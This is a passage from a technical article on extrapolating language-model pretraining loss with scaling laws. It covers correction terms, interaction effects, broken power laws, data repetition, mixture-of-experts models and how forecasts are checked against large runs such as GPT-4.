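The theory suggests a series of terms for this regime. On a d-dimensional surface, the distance to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). Expanding the loss in powers of that distance gives terms in D^(−n/d), D^(−(n+1)/d) and so on, where n is at least 4 if the model is accurate to first order. With n = 4 and d = 12, the first two exponents would be 0.33 and 0.42. Even if the odd powers average out, the second would be only 0.50. These exponents are much closer together than those of the trapezoid rule. The derivation also relies on smoothness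 assumptions that nobody has established for text.

The fitted exponents of about a third for parameters and tokens look resolution-limited. The variance-limited argument also assumes that training runs to completion, but a single pass over the data stops before that. The number of tokens then also sets the number of training steps, so the loss at a fixed model size need not approach its limit as 1/D.

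### Correction terms in solvable models

Mathematicians can calculate the whole loss curve for some simplified models, including the terms after the first. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) studies a model that learns only how to combine N fixed random features. The target has many components, and the later ones contribute less to the loss and take longer to learn. In one of the paper's simulations, the kth component contributes k^(−1.5) to the loss and takes a time proportional to k^1.25 to learn.

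Early in training, the penalty for finite size in this model is proportional to 1/N, as in the variance-limited regime. Late in training, it is proportional to N^(−0.5), because the model cannot learn components beyond about the Nth. A developer who compared model sizes after short runs would therefore find a size exponent twice as large as the one that governs long runs.

The model leaves out feature learning. When Bordelon and colleagues trained image networks that could change their features, the loss fell faster with compute than the theory predicted.

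*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a similar model trained in a single pass. The model's loss contains one term that depends on the number of parameters, one that depends on the number of steps, one that depends on both, and one for the noise of random batches. Two properties of the data determine which terms dominate, and this gives four main phases with different compute-optimal behavior.

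In one of the paper's examples, the best number of parameters and the number of steps both grow as the square root of compute. Substituting this into the four terms gives the following powers of compute:

| Term | Compute exponent |
|---|---|
| Mixed term, steps and parameters | 0.643 |
| Batch noise | 0.643 |
| Parameters only | 0.700 |
| Steps only | 1.000 |

The first two terms merge into one leading term. The third shrinks only slightly faster, with its size relative to the leading term falling by 12% for each tenfold increase in compute. A fitted exponent would therefore approach 0.643 very slowly. Paquette and colleagues observed this kind of drift, which lasted over an extremely wide range of compute near the boundary between two phases. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that models with more than 1,000 parameters are large enough if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is acceptable, but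 a frontier forecast needs an error about a tenth as large.

A different approach, borrowed from statistical physics, also predicts several corrections. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), the first correction to the simplest theory has two terms, each with its own exponent.

### Logarithms

Some solvable models do not give powers at all. Word frequencies in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k^q, with q close to 1. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied how this affects a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone. When q is above 1, the error falls as a power of the number of training steps. When q is exactly 1 and the vocabulary has d words, the share of the initial error that remains after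 t steps of gradient descent is about

1 − ln t/ln d

This prediction was close to the measured curve for real web text with a vocabulary of 32,000.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, found the same pattern for model size. They represented each word with N random numbers and trained only the weights applied to them. With plenty of data, q equal to 1, and N much smaller than d, the error is proportional to ln(d/N)/ln d. They measured q at 0.935 for WikiText-2 and 0.944 for OpenWebText, just below the value of 1 at which the logarithm appears.

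Each tenfold increase in N then lowers the error by the same amount, so Aitken's formula would return an exponent of zero and no finite floor. On a log-log plot, the local slope of this error is 1/ln(d/N). For a vocabulary of d = 50,257, the slope would be 0.14 at N = 50, 0.22 at N = 500 and 0.43 at N = 5,000. These models show that realistic word frequencies need not produce a power law, but they use squared error and one word of context, so they do not show that a transformer's loss is logarithmic.

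A logarithm that multiplies a power is harder to notice. If the reducible loss is K·C^(−a)·ln(C/C_0), where C_0 is a reference amount of compute, its local exponent is

a − 1/ln(C/C_0)

With a = 1/6 and C_0 equal to one FLOP, the local exponent is 0.145 at 10^20 FLOPs and 0.150 at 10^26. It rises by about 0.001 for each tenfold increase in compute, while seed noise gives a three-run estimate of the exponent a standard deviation of 0.009. If C_0 is 10^17 FLOPs, however, the local exponent rises from 0.022 to 0.118 over the same range.

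If the error term includes a logarithm, using the true power but ignoring the logarithm can give a worse forecast than using the measured local slope. Multiplying the synthetic example's reducible loss by ln C, scaled to leave the loss at 10^19 FLOPs unchanged, gives losses of 3.000, 2.661 and 2.416 for the three small runs and 1.912 at 10^26. The two-run formula with the true exponent of 1/6 gives a forecast of 1.969, 0.057 nats too high. Aitken's formula gives an estimated exponent of 0.142 and a forecast of 1.905, only 0.007 too low.

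Aitken's formula works well because a small change in the exponent a changes C^(−a) by an amount proportional to C^(−a)·ln C, which is almost the same effect as adding a logarithmic term. For small errors, estimating the exponent is therefore equivalent to cancelling two terms, C^(−a) and C^(−a)·ln C. This equivalence also explains why the formula amplifies noise so much. Applying Richardson's elimination twice with an exponent of 1/6 gives weights of 2.8, −8.8 and 7.0 for the 10^26 forecast, the same as the sensitivities of Aitken's forecast.

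### Two nearly equal exponents

At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla law's two error terms remain separate powers of compute:

L = E + A′·C^(−α/2) + B′·C^(−β/2)

With the exponents from the Chinchilla replication, the two powers are 0.174 and 0.183. The recursive table of eliminations can cancel both terms with three runs. When each run has r times the compute of the one before, the absolute weights in the estimate of the floor sum to

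(1 + q_1)/(1 − q_1) × (1 + q_2)/(1 − q_2), with q_1 = r^(−α/2) and q_2 = r^(−β/2)

For runs a factor of ten apart, this is 5.06 × 4.82, so in the worst case the error in the estimated floor would be about 24 times the error in the small runs. For the trapezoid rule with powers of 2 and 4 and halved steps, the same formula gives 1.67 × 1.13, or 1.9.

Eliminating both terms separately also removes very little more error than treating them as one. Suppose each term contributes 0.6 nats at 10^19 FLOPs. By 10^26, the first makes up 54% of the reducible loss, up from 50%, so their sum behaves almost exactly like one power with an exponent of 0.1785. The next table compares forecasts at 10^26 FLOPs from runs at 10^19 to 10^21, with seed noise of 0.0027 nats. The single-term forecast uses only the two larger runs.

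| Method | Bias | Noise | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined term | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Both terms cancelled | 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The combined term is better even if the two contributions are very unequal. If all the reducible loss came from the term with exponent 0.174, using 0.1785 would add a bias of 0.011 nats, for a total error of 0.014 nats. The original Chinchilla exponents give powers that are further apart, 0.17 and 0.14, but the bias from combining equal contributions is still only 0.0003 nats.

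These results assume that the forecaster knows the exponents. An error of 0.01 in the combined exponent would affect the forecast far more than the choice between one error term and two.

### Parameters and data interact

The two-term calculation also assumes that the penalties for too few parameters and too little data add together. Videau and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by estimating the slope of the loss surface directly from the Farseer runs. Under any additive law, the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on the amount of data. But they found that extra parameters usually lowered the loss more when the model was trained on more data, and extra data usually lowered it more when the model was larger.

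Because of this interaction, the errors of an additive fit form a saddle shape, small in the middle of the grid and opposite in sign toward neighboring corners. With an interaction in this direction, the fit tends to predict too low a loss for a small model with a lot of data or a large model with little, and too high a loss when the model and dataset are both small or both large. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports a similar pattern for models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

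The Skaling law adds one exponent, k, to describe the interaction:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the Chinchilla law when k is 1, and parameters and data reinforce each other when k is below 1. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula had a similar outer exponent but tied it to the exponents inside the brackets. Videau and colleagues fitted k at 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on SK-Grid. They then compared the law with Chinchilla on runs held out of the fits, and the table gives the average percentage errors in the loss.

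| Held-out runs | Farseer, Chinchilla | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, Chinchilla | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Larger models and more tokens | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The improvement was well above the overall factor of 1.5 to 3 for the biggest SK-Grid runs, but there was almost none for the biggest Farseer runs. Both groups are small, with three SK-Grid runs and seven Farseer runs. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was about 0.77 and the two laws were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues attribute this value of k partly to differences in hyperparameter tuning.

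In a separate test, the OpenEuroLLM study also obtained a fitted k of 0.41. The typical error for its held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model was 0.0056 nats with the Skaling law and 0.0174 with the Chinchilla law. The study extrapolated by only about a factor of ten, and it describes reliability at much larger scales as an open question.

### What the interaction does to cancellation

On the compute-optimal path, the reducible loss is still a single power of compute with the interaction included. Raising the bracket to the power k does not move its minimum, so the two penalties inside it keep a constant ratio. The exponent becomes k·αβ/(α+β), and Richardson's two-run formula still applies with this exponent. The OpenEuroLLM fit gives a value of 0.084, about half of the one sixth that the fixed-exponent hypothesis predicts.

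At any other fixed number of tokens per parameter, the bracket no longer reduces to one or two powers. Write u for the penalty inside the bracket that shrinks more slowly and v for the other. When v is smaller than u,

(u + v)^k = u^k + k·u^(k−1)·v + (k(k−1)/2)·u^(k−2)·v² + …

The series is infinite, and its compute exponents are spaced by half the difference between α and β. With the SK-Grid values, they start at 0.098, 0.148 and 0.198. Cancelling only these three terms, using four runs a factor of ten apart in compute, gives weights whose absolute values sum to about 235. The series also needs many terms to be accurate near the compute-optimal ratio, where u and v are similar in size.

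Cancelling the two Chinchilla terms would remove the wrong powers. Suppose the loss follows the Skaling law at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, with α = 0.49, β = 0.35 and k = 0.41, which are close to the OpenEuroLLM fit. Suppose also that at 10^19 FLOPs the reducible loss is 1.5 nats and the penalties inside the bracket are equal. The Chinchilla fit to the same OpenEuroLLM runs implies powers of 0.140 and 0.127. Cancelling those two terms makes the forecast at 10^26 FLOPs 0.03 nats too high before noise, and seed noise adds a standard deviation of 0.04 nats.

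A single term with an exponent of 0.084 gives a forecast 0.016 nats too low, with noise of 0.013. Using the Chinchilla fit's exponent of 0.133 instead would make the forecast 0.14 nats too high. Combining the terms helps only if the exponent describes the path the runs follow.

The Farseer runs support fitting a curve along one path. For each of 14 ratios of tokens to parameters, Videau and colleagues held out the eight runs with the most compute. For ratios near the optimum, a separate power law with a floor at each ratio had an average error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for one Skaling law fitted to all the ratios and 3.47% for one Chinchilla law. A developer can't use the separate curves to choose a ratio, though, and the two joint laws give different optimal ratios. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, the Chinchilla fit to Farseer puts the optimum at about 380 tokens per parameter, while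 the Skaling fit puts it between 20 and 40.

Adding a product term, G/(N^μ·D^ν), to the Chinchilla law can match the observed interaction only if G is negative. At a fixed ratio the term would be one more power of compute, which Richardson's method could cancel, but both Skaling studies reject this apparently simpler formula because a negative G can make it predict a higher loss for a larger model. The mixed term in the solvable model of Paquette and colleagues is positive, so it does not explain the interaction either.

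Learning-rate decay can introduce another dependence on scale. In the OpenEuroLLM experiments, the decay phases took about 79% of all compute, so a developer might want to skip them in the small runs. But *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* found that decay lowered the loss more for larger models and tended to lower it more for longer runs. Forecasts from runs without decay would therefore need a correction that changes with scale, and subtracting a constant would not be enough.

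We don't know whether the interaction persists at the frontier. Liu and Gore expect the additive formula to become accurate for large, well-trained models, with interactions as smaller corrections that fade. Under the Skaling law with a constant k, the interaction never fades, because the two penalties keep the same ratio along the compute-optimal path. It is hard to tell from existing runs which view is right, because a change in k can be offset by a change in the fitted floor. On Farseer, adding k lowered the fitted floor from 0.45 to 0.03 nats, but Videau and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the floor is near zero, because none of their runs were large enough for the loss to level off. A direct test would be to fit k separately to groups of increasingly large, well-tuned runs. As the runs get larger, k should rise toward 1 if Liu and Gore are right and stay near 0.4 if the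 Skaling law holds.

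## Changes of regime between the small runs and the frontier run

Richardson's method assumes that the target belongs to the same sequence as the small runs. This assumption can fail even for the trapezoid rule. Suppose the curve 1/x between 1 and 2 has an added spike, 0.01 wide, near x = 1.3. Grids with one, two and four strips have no point inside the spike, so their estimates converge smoothly on ln 2, just as they would without it. The true area is larger by the area of the spike, which cannot be detected from the three estimates.

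A break in the curve and a change of recipe can make a loss forecast go wrong in the same way. A break is a scale at which the curve's exponent or form changes although the recipe stays the same. A developer may change the recipe between the small runs and the large one because, for example, the large run needs more text than the developer has. Recipe changes are easier to handle, since a developer usually knows about them in advance and can measure their effect at small scale.

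### A formula for broken curves

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

L = E + b·x^(−c_0) · Π (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

Here x is whatever the developer scales up, such as compute, parameters or data, and Π multiplies one factor for each break i.

| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Loss floor |
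| b | Size of the reducible loss |
| c_0 | Exponent before the first break |
| d_i | Scale at which break i occurs |
| c_i | Change in the exponent at break i |
| f_i | Width of break i; a smaller value means a sharper break |

With no breaks, this is the ordinary scaling law. With one break, the exponent at scale x is

c_0 + c_1·u/(1 + u), where u = (x/d_1)^(1/f_1)

The exponent is about c_0 well below the break, where u is close to zero, and about c_0 + c_1 well above it. About four fifths of the change happens between 10^(−f) and 10^f times the break's location, so a break with f = 1 is spread over a factor of 100 in scale.

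Caballero and colleagues fitted the broken law and four simpler formulas to the smaller scales in a public collection of scaling curves, then used each fit to predict the larger scales. The broken law gave the best prediction on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks, while the next best formula was best on 14% and 10%. The broken law can also describe curves that the simpler formulas cannot, such as double descent, in which the error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows.

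The law has three constants plus three more for each break, so fitting even one break takes at least six runs. With enough breaks the law can match any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence that it will extrapolate well. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest available runs, fitting the law to the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the version that best predicts the held-out losses.

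### A break beyond the small runs

Suppose that in the synthetic example the exponent halves, from 1/6 to 1/12, at 10^23 FLOPs. The small runs at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs still fit the original formula perfectly, so the forecast at 10^26 remains 1.882, but the actual loss is 1.945. The original formula predicted that loss at 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, and reaching 1.882 would take 10^29.

A gradual break has some effect on the losses of the small runs. The next table shows the results of Aitken's formula, which estimates the exponent and floor from the three runs, for breaks of different widths.

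| Break at 10^23 | Extra loss at 10^21 | Estimated exponent | Forecast at 10^26 | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly sharp | 0 | 0.167 | 1.882 | 1.945 |
| f = 1 | 0.0005 | 0.167 | 1.884 | 1.945 |
| f = 2 | 0.009 | 0.172 | 1.912 | 1.946 |

Even the widest of these breaks would be hard to recognize. It raises the largest run's loss by more than three times the seed noise of 0.0027 nats, but the fit absorbs the change by slightly raising the exponent and floor. The fitted exponent rises by 0.005, which is less than its standard deviation of 0.009, even though the true exponent falls after the break.

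Caballero and colleagues studied this limit with a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. Even after averaging more than a thousand seeds at each dataset size, they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit extended to at least 720 examples. When they repeated the exercise on noise-free points generated from the fitted formula, they still needed points up to the break at about 415.

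They conclude that if a sufficiently sharp break lies far enough beyond the data, no current method can extrapolate past it. More seeds don't help, because they reduce noise but add no information about the break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most existing methods predict only a single curve. A method that predicts a range of curves could allow for breaks, but it would need an assumption about how common they are.

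The only direct way to check for a change of regime is to train larger models. In the example with a sharp break, a run at 10^24 FLOPs, 1% of the target's compute, would have a loss of 2.013, compared with a forecast of 1.976. If the exponent before the break is known, the noise in that comparison is about 0.008 nats, so the gap of 0.037 nats would be obvious.

The developer would then have to choose carefully which runs to use in a new fit. Aitken's formula applied to runs at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24, which straddle the break, gives an exponent of 0.43 and forecasts a loss of 1.990 at 10^26, which is 0.045 nats too high. The developer could at least tell from the sudden jump in the exponent that one power law no longer fits, but would need several runs above the break to predict the loss at 10^26.

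### Breaks in pretraining loss

Most of the clear breaks in the collection are in benchmark scores. Caballero and colleagues write that loss on text like the training data usually, but not always, follows a power law. Five of their 20 language tasks track language-model loss against the amount of training data. The table compares typical prediction errors for a power law with a floor and for the broken power law.

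| Model size | Power law with floor | Broken law |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 134 million | 0.15% | 0.09% |
| 262 million | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 453 million | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 1.07 billion | 0.17% | 0.10% |

At a loss of 2.5 nats, the ordinary power law's largest error would be about 0.004 nats, so there is little reason to add a break for these curves. However, cross-entropy curves can have breaks. For five machine-translation models, which also learn by predicting tokens, the ordinary law's errors ranged from 1.0% to 5.6%, and the broken law's from 0.1% to 1.7%.

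This evidence is not enough to estimate how often pretraining loss curves have breaks. Caballero and colleagues chose their plots to show the region around a break, so the share of curves with breaks in their paper doesn't indicate how common breaks are. The language-model curves number only five, and each keeps the model size fixed.

Other successful extrapolations cover much shorter distances than a forecast from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOPs, which spans a factor of 100,000. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) predicted training losses at 20 times the largest compute in its fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) accurately predicted seven Farseer runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the runs in its fit.

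If Cagnetta and colleagues' theory is right, the change in WikiText's correlations at about 32 tokens could produce a break. Gradual drift from smaller error terms can look like a break over a short range, but it continues at every scale.

### When the large run repeats its text

Running out of new text can change the curve in the same way as a break, but the developer can calculate where the text will run out. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^21 FLOPs needs 58 billion tokens and a run of 10^26 FLOPs needs 18 trillion. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed duplicates from 15 trillion English tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and was left with 3.7 trillion. A developer with only that text would start repeating it at about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs. The small runs would not repeat any text, but the 10^26 FLOP target run would use each token about five times.

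*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the standard scaling laws do not distinguish repeated tokens from new ones. To do so, let U be the number of unique tokens, so that D, the total number processed, is U times the number of passes. Bryant and Liu's formula from May 2026 gives each its own term. In this notation it is

L = E + (L_0 − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = A/N^α + B/D^β + W·N^γ/U^δ

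L_0 is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. It equals the natural log of the vocabulary size, or 10.8 nats for 50,257 tokens. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L_0. When h is small, the fraction is close to h, and the formula becomes the Chinchilla law with a third penalty.

The third penalty represents overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that do not help it predict other text. The penalty rises with model size and falls with the amount of unique text. It does not depend on the number of passes, because L is the lowest validation loss reached during training. A developer who stops training at that point avoids the damage from later passes.

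Bryant and Liu fitted the formula to 232 model and data configurations that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. Most of these configurations repeat training text. For a model with 450 million parameters trained on 17.4 billion tokens, of which 795 million are unique, the fitted constants imply that doubling the unique text would lower the loss by about 0.10 nats, while doubling the model's size would raise it by about 0.01. Under the Chinchilla law, a larger model always lowers the loss if the number of tokens stays the same.

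Limited text also raises the lowest loss that training can reach. With 795 million unique tokens and unlimited compute, the fitted formula puts this floor at about 3.05 nats, reached with roughly 590 million parameters. With unlimited text, the floor is 2.11 nats. Richardson's method applied to runs on new text would estimate the 2.11 floor, which the data-limited run can never approach.

To test extrapolation, Bryant and Liu held out roughly the top tenth of each dataset, ranked by compute or by amount of unique text. The table gives typical percentage errors. The effective-data law is Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, in which each repeat of the text counts as less new text than the one before.

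| Held-out runs | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff, most compute | 9.3 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Muennighoff, most unique text | 10.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| TinyStories, most compute | 16.7 | 7.9 | 18.3 |
| Chinchilla, most compute | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Farseer, most compute | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Bryant and Liu tested six formulas in 18 comparisons, which also covered images and physics simulations. The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of them, and TinyStories is one of the two exceptions. The formula's errors on repeated text are still large for a forecast. At a loss of 3.1 nats, a 6% error is 0.19 nats, more than twice the reducible loss that remains at 10^26 FLOPs in the synthetic example.

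A developer can estimate the overfitting penalty only if some of the small runs repeat text. In runs without repetition, U equals D, so the second and third penalties both depend on the same token count. When Bryant and Liu fitted the Chinchilla runs, which use each token once, the third term supplied 64% of h at the center of the data, but it was acting only as another power of D.

### Measuring the cost of repetition

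Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost at the end of training. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs and used it to predict the rest as if every token were new. The predictions were too low, and the gap grew faster than in proportion to the number of extra passes. It was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest correction adds

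P·(R − 1)·N/U

to the Chinchilla law, where R is the number of passes and P is a fitted constant.

The correction changes which model size and number of passes over the data are best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the Chinchilla law gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and 10 passes, while a fuller version of the corrected law gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the second had a loss 0.14 nats lower. They also varied weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, so P depends on the training recipe as well as the dataset.

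Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on the same number of new tokens. They used models with 23 to 361 million parameters and found that the extra held-out loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

0.0203·z^1.07, with z = (R − 1)·N/U

A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. At up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as new ones after four or five passes. With a fixed amount of text, the fitted law has a lowest achievable loss. Compute beyond the amount needed to reach it makes the loss worse, however the developer divides that compute between model size and passes. For 500 million unique tokens, the lowest loss was at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes.

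For the 10^26-FLOP run with 3.7 trillion unique tokens, z is 0.97 and the extra loss is 0.020 bits per byte. At four to five bytes per token, that is 0.055 to 0.07 nats per token, about as much as the synthetic break. The calculation is only illustrative because the run would have about 910 billion parameters, 2,500 times as many as the largest model in Chai and Xiong's fit.

Under their formula, the target should also stay in the same sequence if every run makes the same number of passes and has the same number of tokens per parameter, because z is then the same at every scale. The penalty is therefore constant and becomes part of the floor in Richardson's method. In the example above, the developer would train the 10^21-FLOP run for about five passes over 12 billion tokens instead of one pass over 58 billion. Lovelace and colleagues' simple penalty is also constant under this rule. Bryant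 and Liu's fitted penalty would shrink by about 30% between 10^21 and 10^26 FLOPs, though its exponents are very uncertain.

The *InfoLaw* experiments are a warning against relying on this. Liu and colleagues shrank the source text in proportion to each run, so that in one of their mixtures the best 5% of documents repeated about 16 times at every scale. A standard power law fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters still predicted too low a loss for larger models. Their own law, which counts repeats separately for each quality level, predicted the loss of runs with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. However, they calculated loss from accuracy on five benchmarks, so the result may not carry over to pretraining loss. Their law also has no loss floor. If the standard power law had none either, it would have predicted too low a loss even if repetition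 added only a constant penalty.

The order in which data repeats also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong found that, at the same model size and token count, repeating one portion of the data several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. A recipe therefore has to specify when text repeats as well as how often.

### A different data mixture

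Developers may also change the proportions of web text, code and other sources before a large run. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured how much the training-loss curve depends on the source. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, including one made entirely of code, with up to 4.8 × 10^19 FLOPs per run. For models with the same N and D, the losses on any two datasets followed

L_new − E_new = q·(L_old − E_old)^κ

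The constant κ is the ratio of the two datasets' exponents. It ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 across all pairs, and both extremes came from pairing the code dataset StarCoder with the mostly web-based SlimPajama. The multiplier q varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72.

In the synthetic example, 0.082 nats of reducible loss remain at 10^26 FLOPs. Changing only κ would give between 0.059 and 0.110 nats, and changing only q would give between 0.045 and 0.141. The floor would change too, because some text is inherently more predictable than other text. These ranges reflect differences between whole datasets, so a modest adjustment to a mixture should matter less.

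Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a developer who changes datasets can convert an existing scaling law instead of repeating the whole series of small runs. With as few as eight models trained on the new dataset, the converted law gave much better predictions than a new law fitted to those eight alone. The conversion leaves the best model size for each compute budget unchanged. They tested it at 10^21 FLOPs and left open whether it holds for other pairs of datasets.

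### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with several alternative versions of each, called experts, and uses only one or a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters can then grow with little extra compute per token. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, N becomes the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for a given token.

In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues trained more than 280 models with 1 to 32 experts and up to 2.7 billion active parameters. They fitted one formula for training loss in which the coefficients and exponents depend on the number of experts. The last two columns below show the results of applying their fitted values to the best model at each compute budget.

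| Experts | Parameter exponent | Token exponent | Compute exponent | Loss at 10^20 | Loss at 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.094 | 2.59 | 2.16 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.098 | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.098 | 2.47 | 2.07 |

The parameter and token exponents change considerably in opposite directions, so the compute exponent hardly changes. Most of the benefit comes from smaller coefficients. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants. But Ludziejewski and colleagues assumed the same loss floor for every model, and an error in that assumption would affect the fitted exponents.

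Using small models without experts to forecast the loss of a 32-expert model at 10^22 FLOPs would give a value 0.09 nats too high. Scaling the forecast's reducible loss by the ratio measured with a single 32-expert run at 10^20 FLOPs would reduce the error to about 0.01 nats, before noise.

That correction requires training each model with its own best token-to-parameter ratio and settings. At 10^20 FLOPs, the fitted optimum is about 6 tokens per active parameter for a model without experts and 37 for one with 32 experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that models with more experts need a lower learning rate. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports that the best learning rate falls and the best batch size grows as a smaller share of the model is active. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses five factors in its formula, including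 the number of active experts, because their effects on the loss depend on one another. If several of these factors change between the small runs and the target, one corrective run will not be enough.

### What a fixed recipe can prevent

One response to these problems is that many apparent breaks come from inconsistent experiments. A curve can bend because the small runs were poorly tuned, or because the number of experts or tokens per parameter changed between runs. Developers can avoid these inconsistencies by writing down the rules for every scale before the first run and testing them on progressively larger models, as the Delphi project did. A bend that still appears is much more likely to be a real change of regime.

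The rules themselves can fail beyond the tested range. For example, Ludziejewski and colleagues point out that Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula for the learning rate gives a negative value for models with more than about 10 billion parameters. Results from smaller models would not have revealed the problem. Evaluating the formula at the target size easily reveals it, but a plausible, slightly wrong learning rate would be harder to notice.

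A fixed recipe also doesn't remove the limit on available text. The small runs can repeat their data as often as the target run will, but how much repetition raises the loss may still change with model size. A fixed recipe also can't prevent a break caused by the structure of language or by the way large networks learn, and only runs beyond the break would show it.

The forecast does not cover reinforcement learning after pretraining, which adjusts the model to earn higher rewards, such as those for correct answers or responses that people prefer. The model is no longer trained to predict the next token of existing text, so its pretraining loss can rise while its rewards improve. Caballero and colleagues fitted a separate curve to a language model trained on human feedback. To forecast this stage, a developer also needs small reinforcement-learning runs, with a separate measure of performance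 and a separate test for breaks.

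## Forecasts checked against large runs

A completed large run tests the exponent, the loss floor and the training recipe together. Few developers have completed a run large enough to test a long extrapolation and published both the forecast and the result. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's account of GPT-4, from a 2024 academic study, and from Marin, an open project that registered forecasts in 2026 before its runs had finished.

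### How to score a forecast

Developers usually report the percentage error in the total loss, which makes almost any forecast look good because most of the loss is an irreducible floor. In the synthetic example, the loss at 10^26 FLOPs is 1.882 nats, of which the floor is 1.800. A forecast of 1.800 would be only 4.3% too low, even though it leaves out all the reducible loss.

Dividing the error by the forecast's reducible loss gives a more informative score. Another is equivalent compute, the compute at which the forecast curve reaches the measured loss. As a ratio to the compute that the run used, it is

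equivalent compute ratio = ((measured − E)/(forecast − E))^(−1/a)

A ratio of 0.9 means the run reached only the loss that the curve predicted for 90% of its compute. The table shows these scores for the synthetic example.

| Error in total loss | Target (FLOPs) | Error in nats | Share of reducible loss | Ratio if loss is too high | Ratio if loss is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10^23 | 0.004 | 1.6% | 0.91 | 1.10 |
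| 0.2% | 10^26 | 0.004 | 4.6% | 0.76 | 1.33 |
| 1% | 10^23 | 0.021 | 8.0% | 0.63 | 1.65 |
| 1% | 10^26 | 0.019 | 23% | 0.29 | 4.8 |

A 0.2% error in the predicted loss is therefore equivalent to a change of about 10% in compute at 10^23 FLOPs and about 30% at 10^26. The reducible loss is smaller in larger runs, so the same percentage error is a larger fraction of it.

Both of the better scores depend on the fitted floor and exponent, which are uncertain. In the earlier table of curves with different assumed floors, a measured loss 0.2% below the forecast at 10^26 FLOPs is equivalent to 23% more compute if the floor is 1.70 and 52% more if it is 1.90. Developers should therefore also publish the error in nats, which does not depend on the fit.

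The change in compute that corresponds to a 1% error in forecast loss also depends on the test text. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports held-out losses for four of the company's models. On private code, going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOPs lowered the loss from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte, or 4%, so a 1% error corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. On math problems, the same increase lowered the loss by 9%, so a 1% error corresponds to a factor of only about 1.3.

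### GPT-4 and over-trained models

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on held-out text from its own codebase by fitting a single power of compute plus a constant floor to smaller runs, each of which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to the company's 2023 technical report, staff made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using its partial results. OpenAI published the forecast only together with the outcome. It described the forecast as highly accurate and showed it on a chart, but gave no numerical error. Some accounts quote a compute ratio of 1,000, which comes from a separate forecast of GPT-4's coding scores.

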